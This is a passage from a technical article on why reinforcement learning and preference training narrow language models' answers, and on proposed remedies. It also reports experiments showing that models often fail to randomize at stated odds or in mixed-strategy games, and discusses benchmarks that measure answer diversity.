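An answer can also start out more likely because there are more ways to reach it. In one experiment, a program moved across a grid toward one of two equally rewarded goals, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. It found both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time. A language model might similarly favor an answer because there are more ways to phrase it.

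### Drift among right answers

Real training estimates the slope from a limited number of samples, and the noise can reduce variety even when all rewards are equal. Suppose two answers both earn 1, the model gives each a 50 percent probability, and each training step raises the score of whichever answer the model produced. The average change in the probabilities is zero, but any step from 50/50 makes one answer more likely than the other.

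Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove more generally that once a model gives only right answers, further training of this kind never, on average, brings it closer to an even spread over those answers, as measured by KL divergence. They trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. After reaching 100 percent accuracy on its training problems, the model kept losing variety until it gave a single route for each pair of endpoints.

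How far a model drifts toward a single answer depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When every answer in the group is correct, the differences are all zero and the drift stops.

Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate the value of each possible next step. Equally good steps end up with equal scores, so the model's routes stay varied. But the method needs feedback on individual steps. When the researchers rewarded only the finished route, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

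### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose removing the factor pᵢ by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The equation becomes

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ,

which comes to rest when each probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, the first score starts with a rate of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and the second with 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so the less common right answer catches up and the model settles at 50/50/0.

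The test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The figures are the share of all valid solutions that each trained model found over repeated samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
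| Logical formulas that fit the observations | 10% | 61% |

The method has to estimate each answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. This works for puzzles, where a program can tell that two solutions are the same. But if a model writes 16 essays, no two will match, so every essay gets the same adjustment. The method then does nothing unless someone first sorts the essays by content. The method also doesn't work with training methods that use a second model to estimate rewards in advance.

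A model that samples answers in proportion to reward would give the inferior answer 20 percent of the time if the rewards were 1, 1 and 0.5. Adding 1 to every reward in the original example would make no difference to ordinary training, but here it changes the target from 50/50/0 to 40/40/20. Developers would therefore have to set the scale of their rewards much more carefully than they need to now.

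### What a KL penalty changes

Most developers don't train on reward alone. They add a KL penalty, which ties the model to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's, R(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

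π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to work out when the best policy is a varied one. The odds between two answers are

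π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, however weak the penalty. With β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities in the three-answer example are 62.5 percent, 37.5 percent and about 0.001 percent. The formula shows that a KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, whereas Sinha and colleagues say that penalties of this kind only delay collapse.

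If the rewards differ even slightly, the penalty may do little. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same gap multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A scoring model rarely gives two essays the same score, so at that setting a meaningless difference in score can determine which essay everyone gets.

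No single penalty strength β solves this. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.75, another has a reward of 1, and the reference model makes the first 6.7 times as likely as the second. The trained model makes them equally likely only if β is about 0.13. Raising β favors the first answer, and lowering it favors the second. Other pairs of answers would need a different β.

Preserving the reference odds also achieves only a little if those odds were lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored at the start. The formula doesn't predict a complete collapse here, so drift during training probably contributed.

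### Paying more for unlikely answers

Their remedy, mode anchoring, adjusts the rewards so that the optimum is even. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.05, which moves the optimum from 62.5/37.5 to 50/50. Adding β log 3 to the reward for site A could extend the method to the inspector's 75/25 odds, although the researchers tested only even odds.

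With mode anchoring, many runs of the 1-or-2 task came close to an even split. In a creative writing test, the better of two versions of the method averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 both under GRPO and before training, and a separate scoring model rated its answers higher. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve and stayed below its level before training.

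Both research groups also trained models to design drug molecules, and their results are hard to reconcile. Sinha and colleagues report that inverse probability scaling raised the number of good molecules from 418 to 1,580 on the stricter setting of one task. On a task of the same name, GX-Chen and colleagues got 1,614 from the standard method and 1,796 from mode anchoring, a difference well within the variation between runs. The larger gain from inverse probability scaling may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

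Mode anchoring treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, so a developer gives up some quality at the top for variety. It also makes individual texts equally likely, so an opinion that can be phrased in many ways still appears more often than one that can be phrased in only a few.

### A dispute about the direction of the penalty

Some researchers blame mode collapse on the usual order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. They expect this order to make a model settle on one peak of the target distribution, and the reverse order to make it cover all the peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this view. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), adds a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled answers toward target probabilities that rise with reward.

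On text versions of hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9 percent of the quality of a reference solution, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO. On six sets of mathematics problems, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for GRPO. These are useful gains in quality, but they are weak evidence that DMPO keeps answers varied. The researchers report that entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO, which they interpret as more confident reasoning. On a version of the problems with pictures, the matching term used alone scored 38.5 percent, about the same as GRPO's 38.4 percent.

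GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. The familiar contrast between the two orders applies to models too simple to fit the target. A language model is flexible enough to fit a target with several peaks under either order, so the shape of the target matters more. They also show that swapping the order in the penalty still gives a target with one dominant answer under common settings. Their argument is more convincing because it follows from the optimum.

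### Small majorities become near certainties

The usual model of people's choices in RLHF, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the share s of people who prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their rewards, with R(A) − R(B) = log(s/(1 − s)). Putting this gap into the formula for the odds gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that preference training can amplify majority preferences. Developers typically set the KL penalty weight, β, between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds among people to the 10th power or higher. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, their odds are 1.5 to 1, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers even odds, the trained model would give A about 98 percent of the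 time.

| People who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Suppose people in the city that split 50, 30 and 20 percent over car-free streets choose between any two of the positions in those proportions. At β = 0.1, the model then recommends a broad expansion 99.4 percent of the time, exemptions 0.6 percent and no change 0.01 percent.

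The effect extends to choices that nobody has a strong view about. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept naming her Dr. Amelia.

Soft preference learning splits the KL penalty in two. One part rewards entropy, with strength α, and the other penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference model, with strength β. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α). Ordinary training is the case where α = β. With α = 1 and even reference odds, the model reproduces a 60/40 split among people.

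Soft preference learning and raising the temperature after training both aim to make a model's answers more varied. Soft preference learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers, while raising the temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately and soon produces words that don't exist. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, soft preference learning matched or beat higher temperatures on every combination of three measures of variety and three of quality. On hard mathematics problems, it beat standard training when the model had many attempts, by 10 percent after 128, but standard training did better on easy and medium problems.

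The method can preserve errors along with disagreements. In the three-answer example, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 leaves the wrong answer at 15 percent. People disagreed on about 37 percent of comparisons in the data used by Slocum and colleagues, who note that much of this disagreement is probably random error that a majority view would filter out. They got the best results with α between the values for ordinary training and full proportionality.

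### Raters who prefer the familiar

When two answers get equal rewards, training preserves the reference model's odds between them, but human raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people favor text that seems typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the finding as a tendency for raters to prefer the answer to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters like would include it.

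The bias grows as β shrinks. Suppose raters add a bonus of a × log π_ref(y) to an answer's true quality. At the optimum, the trained model's probabilities for equally good answers are then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β). If the reference model splits two such answers 60/40 and a is 0.1, the trained model splits them 69/31 at β = 0.1 and 99/1 at β = 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one from the list. A model that strongly favors one joke can repeat it whenever it is asked for a single joke, but listing it five times would be a poor answer to a request for five.

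In an independent test, asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on questions with many correct ones. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 78 percent of the correct answers using Verbalized Sampling and 93 percent using the plain request. An older 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89 and 92 percent, respectively. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once. But the test measured coverage, not whether the stated probabilities were reliable, which matters to a developer who wants to sample from them.

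Other methods change the training data or the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that train on many valid answers to the same request, keep good but rare answers when choosing training examples, or reward novelty directly.

### Where the variety disappears

Developers usually train a chat model in stages, so researchers can measure how much variety its answers lose at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

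The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. DPO comes second and reinforcement learning third. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
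|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning began, so optimizing for expected reward can't be the main cause in these models. Fine-tuning trains a model to copy the distribution of its examples, and Think's 2.3 million examples came from only two other models. Instruct, which started from the fine-tuned version of Think and was then trained on examples from more sources, recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

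RL-Zero's result is surprising at first, because its training had no KL penalty to protect variety. The models may not have trained long enough to reach the stage where probability slowly shifts among right answers. They still solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Some of the lost variety was harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. The researchers separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the decline remained. In mathematics, 57 to 64 percent remained, and on one of the two programming tests, less than 10 percent did. Think's variety fell most on questions about values and common misconceptions, by nearly 80 percent. In creative writing, a judge model rated the stories of Think and Instruct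 above the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the stories had become much more alike.

Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 18 percent. The answers said much the same thing but used at least as many different words as before, so a developer who checks only for repeated phrases could miss the loss of variety.

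The study covers one family of fairly small models, and the lines differ in more than their data, so it can't prove that narrow data caused the loss. It also measures the spread of a model's choices, while Jang and colleagues' stage-by-stage tests measure accuracy by comparing those choices with the odds the model was supposed to match.

### Losing the ability to take another view

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users still can. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end, then checked what each copy chose by default and when told to follow a stated view.

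Fine-tuned models gave the trained view by default almost every time after a small part of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they became worse at taking the opposite view when asked, even on topics left out of training. Weaker KL penalties made both effects stronger. The decline in taking the opposite view came later in open-ended answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option when asked could still argue for it.

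A model might fail such a request because it refuses or because it can't tell which choice fits the view. Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the matching choice and found that this ability declined at about the same rate. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. They then trained the most affected Llama models just to identify which choice matched which view. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may explain some of the improvement.

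This is encouraging for developers who want a firm default, because it suggests they can keep one without losing the alternatives. It doesn't help when the default itself should be a mixture. For that case the researchers add a second penalty to RLHF, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from a target mix q chosen by the developer. They prove that the best policy changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. The resulting mix is proportional to

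p(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a,

where p(s) is the share of view s under ordinary RLHF and a runs from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets stronger. If RLHF has turned a 60/40 split into 98/2 and the target is 60/40, a = 0.5 gives only about 90/10, and a = 0.9 gives 68/32. A developer needs a strong penalty to undo most of the sharpening, and pays for it in reward.

A second language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen values and rates the view each answer expresses. In two preliminary tests with a Llama model, the method moved the mix of views closer to its target on one scale, but on another scale the model learned to favor one side. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the method preserves the model's ability to follow other views.

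The method compares the target with the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts, to save on samples. A model can therefore meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60 percent of the questions and the other side on the rest, without randomizing on any of them. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled split is what matters in use, where people ask many different questions. Matching the pooled split would not be enough for the inspector, who faces the same question every week.

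## Measuring whether a model can randomize

An AI inspector may choose the wrong odds, or it may choose the right odds but fail to act on them. A developer can correct wrong odds by writing the right ones into the prompt, but that doesn't help a model that can't act on the odds it has.

Foster tested both abilities in the same six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have downloadable weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash run only on their companies' servers. These last three weren't their companies' most capable models when the results came out in November 2026, so stronger models may do better.

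### Choosing the odds

To test how models choose odds, Foster used the uneven version of matching pennies, in which Row should play Top half the time whatever the prize k, and Column should play Left with probability 1/k. The prompt listed both players' earnings and described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant." It did not mention equilibrium or chance. Foster started a new conversation for each decision.

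Language models often favor a particular letter or the first option listed. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of each problem, using three pairs of letters to name the actions, swapping the letters within each pair, and listing the actions in both orders (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). Each downloadable model answered each version 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, at stakes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering.

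| Model | Row plays Top, k = 8 | Column plays Left, k = 4 | Column plays Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

Of the 68 replies Foster read in full, all 12 from Qwen and all 16 from Gemma worked out the equilibrium correctly but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

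The prompt described a one-time decision, and for that case the reasoning is hard to fault, since both actions have the same expected payoff in equilibrium. It fails as a policy because an opponent who has watched other copies of the model knows that Row will play Top.

Haiku and Gemma look much better as Column, choosing Left close to 12.5 percent of the time. But in the sampled replies, they chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium weight, or Left because it gave the two players more money in total, and the reason they used varied between runs. An opponent may find their choices as hard to predict as a random draw, but nothing keeps the frequency of Left at the right level. When k rose from 4 to 8, the correct share of Left halved, but Gemma's share barely changed.

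As Row, Gemini usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top the better choice, but as Column it always played Right because it expected Row to go for the large prize. If two copies of Gemini played each other at k = 8, Row would nearly always earn 1, when it could guarantee itself an average of 1.875.

Gemini's reasoning also mentioned Goeree or Holt, who ran the original experiment, in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and stakes of $100. A well-known game can therefore test a model's memory of the literature as well as its judgment.

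Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of such failures inside four older models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. They began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning.

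The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, nearly always defected. The researchers converted its internal state after each layer into a probability of cooperating. The model leaned toward defecting through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent, but fell to 39 percent at the last layer. By adjusting one component of the internal state at a single layer, the researchers could set the probability of cooperating anywhere from zero to about 92 percent.

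The effect depended on the actions' names. When the researchers renamed them Circle and Square, the larger models no longer cooperated consistently. The same adjustment also failed to control play in matching pennies, so the study better explains why a model misses an equilibrium with one fixed action than why it fails to mix. In 12 randomly generated games that had only a mixed equilibrium, none of the four models came near it.

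### Acting on stated odds

In Foster's other task, which has no opponent, the model is told to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The task uses nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. When the odds were uneven and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the likelier letter. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. A model that sampled correctly would have chosen it about 17 percent of the time.

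The gap between actual and stated frequencies averaged 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A model that always picks the likelier letter, and splits evenly when the odds are 50/50, has an average gap of (1 + 10 + 25 + 33.3 + 0 + 33.3 + 25 + 10 + 1)/9 = 15.4 points. The average also understates how much errors on rare actions can matter. At stated odds of 1 percent, this model is off by only one point, but an inspector following the same rule would never make a surprise visit that it should make one day in 100.

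In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier with other models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each probability. It nearly always answered 0 when the requested probability was just below 50 percent and 1 when it was just above. Seven other models behaved much the same way. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

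They also gave five models a practical problem from genetics. A fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well, 1,000 other fragments clearly belong to gene A, and 1,500 clearly belong to gene B. To keep the totals accurate, the model should assign the fragment to A with probability 0.4. All five models calculated this probability but almost never answered A. If a laboratory had 1,000 such ambiguous fragments and assigned them all to B, gene A's share of the total would fall from 40 to 29 percent.

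Reasoning can make a model worse at randomizing. In Foster's task, Qwen's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. A model that answers immediately gets some variety from the sampling of its one token, whereas a model that reasons tends to settle on the more likely letter before it answers. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. An increase from 0.25 to 1 cut the error of Qwen's immediate answers from 17.6 to 9.1 points but changed Gemma's by less than one point. In the game, higher temperatures pushed choices toward 50/50, which is correct for Row but wrong for Column when k is above 2.

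### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues tested whether models can know a distribution without being able to sample from it. They asked their main model, GPT-4o (2024), for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate requests, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of them. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it always answered A, and when they swapped the odds, it always answered B. It evidently read the odds but took the instruction as a request for the likelier answer.

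When GPT-4o described the target distribution, either by listing 20 sample answers or by giving the probabilities, the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.03 with both methods. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time gave averages between 0.43 and 0.52. One of the eight was a step-by-step recipe for turning a random number into an answer, which failed partly because the numbers the model made up weren't random.

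This comparison makes description look better than it is, because the prompt already stated the target and the model had little to do but repeat it. The 20 items in each list also weren't independent draws. When the researchers requested ten lists for the same target, the items came in nearly the same order each time. A list of one item was about as inaccurate as an ordinary single answer.

Real surveys are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain the results. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. In the usual method, a researcher invents 100 respondents, describes each by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and has the model answer once as each. The average distance between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. Asking the model directly for the percentages in a single request gave an average distance of 0.22.

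Giving the simulated respondents the same backgrounds as Pew's actual respondents didn't help (0.48). The direct method did better even on the 25 questions the model described worst, where the distance was 0.34 for describing and 0.49 for simulating respondents. Part of the problem is that the simulated people are too consistent. In 57 of 100 pairings of a respondent with a question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls, though real people with the same six characteristics often disagree.

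Newer models vary widely in how well they randomize. The distances below are averages over five simple targets, such as a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers.

| Model | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Average distance when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
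| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |

A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with the same number of draws. GPT-5.4 is clearly better than the others at picking numbers, but it gave only 59 different numbers in 200 calls, where fair draws would give about 87. When the newer models wrote lists of 20, none was more than 0.05 from any target.

Jang and colleagues also measured sampling errors at successive stages of training, using Olmo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the base model was given three worked examples and the later versions were given none.

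A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the weight changes from fine-tuning a quarter at a time. Olmo's distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and a Qwen model's rose from 0.20 to 0.46. Further training the Qwen model on code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase. Base models are already unreliable samplers, and training them to follow instructions makes them worse.

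### Choices made in sequence

A model that can see its earlier choices may get the overall frequency right and still be predictable. When Foster had the models make ten choices in a row at even odds and showed them their earlier choices, five of the six chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time. They did this by switching letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for fair draws, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least four times in five.

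Alternating between letters can't match uneven odds, and at those odds Gemma and Qwen tended to choose each letter a fixed number of times per sequence. When told to choose a letter one time in three, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 of the 48. The three commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the more likely letter.

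Yang and Zhang also found that models tend to include a fixed number of 1s within a single reply. They asked for ten digits, each with a 15 percent chance of being 1. Most of the models usually included exactly one 1, which would happen only 35 percent of the time with independent draws. Qwen 3 included no 1s in 98.8 percent of its replies, compared with an expected 20 percent.

In 50 rounds of matching pennies, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested chose each option almost equally often by alternating between the two. One player still finished as many as 64 points ahead.

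### How pooling hides a fixed choice

At k = 2, Foster's game stays the same if the players' actions swap names. The 12 prompts therefore contain each wording twice, once with the first-listed action counted as Top and once with it counted as Bottom. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Exactly half of those replies count as Top, which matches the equilibrium, even though Gemma never varied its choice on any prompt.

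An opponent who knew only the pooled figure would expect to earn 1.5 per game, while one who also knew the order of the options would earn 2 every time.

| Test | Action listed first | Action listed second | Pooled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma plays Top as Row, k = 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini picks the named letter at stated odds of 50/50 | 35% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| Nemotron plays Left as Column, k = 8, $100 stakes | 91% | 2.5% | 47% | 12.5% |

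Survey simulations can improve for the same reason. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and rephrased the questions from call to call, the distance between the simulated answers and Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The varied answers also matched real differences between Democrats and Republicans more closely, so the variation wasn't only noise. This helps pollsters, but it doesn't show that the model can vary its answer to a fixed question, as an inspector must.

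A simple check is to count how often two separate replies to the same prompt agree. If the model chooses action i with probability pᵢ, the agreement rate is Σ pᵢ², which is one half for a fair coin. When the models played Row at k = 2, Gemma's replies agreed 100 percent of the time and Haiku's 97 percent. When Foster gave the models a randomizer, the rates fell to 50 percent for Gemma and 49 percent for Haiku.

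### What an opponent can still gain

The randomizer returned a number between 0 and 1 whenever a model called it. Foster then measured how much an opponent could earn by learning each model's tendencies. For each prompt, he randomly split the replies in half, found the opponent's best action against one half, and calculated what that action earned against the other.

Using separate halves matters because any small sample contains accidental patterns. An opponent who looks at ten fair coin tosses and bets on whichever side came up more often would win, on average, 62 percent of those tosses but only half of the next ten.

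The table gives the average error in the stated-odds task and the opponent's gain in the game, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Error without randomizer (points) | Error with randomizer (points) | Opponent's gain without | Opponent's gain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
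| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the randomizer, all six models followed stated odds about as accurately as chance allows. Yet Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable in the game, by about 4 to 14 percent. The gains against Haiku and Luna weren't statistically significant, but Luna's 95 percent confidence interval extends to 9.3 percent, so the test doesn't rule out that Luna is exploitable too.

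Gemma and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Gemma used the randomizer in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8, where the payoffs made one action look better. Nemotron used it 94 percent of the time at the higher prizes but chose poor odds, playing Left as Column in 31 percent of replies at k = 8. Telling Gemma that it must use the randomizer might help, but Nemotron needs someone else to set the odds.

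### Counting different answers

With open-ended answers, a tester must first decide when two answers count as different. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, including requests for a riddle, an African capital and a roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. A model answers each prompt ten times in separate runs, and a small trained classifier sorts the answers into groups. The number of groups is the "distinct" score. The classifier agreed with human judgments on 79 of 100 test pairs, so it could split ten versions of the same idea into more than one group and give the model a score above 1.

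A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. Each answer has a quality rating from 1 to 10, which counts only if the answer differs from all the earlier ones. Later answers get less weight because the user is less likely to reach them. Ten versions of one idea, each rated 8, score 1.8. If the second answer is a new idea of the same quality, the score is 3.2, and if all ten are different, it is 8.

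| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, but Llama 3.2 1B's low utility suggests that much of its variety wasn't useful. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than most of the models' answers.

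These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *NoveltyBench* scores are scarcer for later models. For example, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which collects results from several creativity tests, lists none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompting can raise the scores. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that a method that varies the model's context increased the number of different answers from GPT-4o mini by 28 percent.

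A model can score high on this benchmark without randomizing well. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die show about eight different numbers on average, so a model that always gave ten different numbers would be avoiding repeats.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers within and across models. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers reported that the metaphors formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible score. Answers to the same prompt often scored above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11.

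Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline for measuring similarity, since any two sensible metaphors about time, for example, share a topic, a language and a rough length. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt does not explain all of the similarity.

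They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, a weaver in 13.6 percent, and many other images appeared less often. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number of images was 1.86 (the exponential of the entropy, which would be 2 if the answers were split equally between two images). Two clusters described the answers poorly, but the answers were still highly concentrated.

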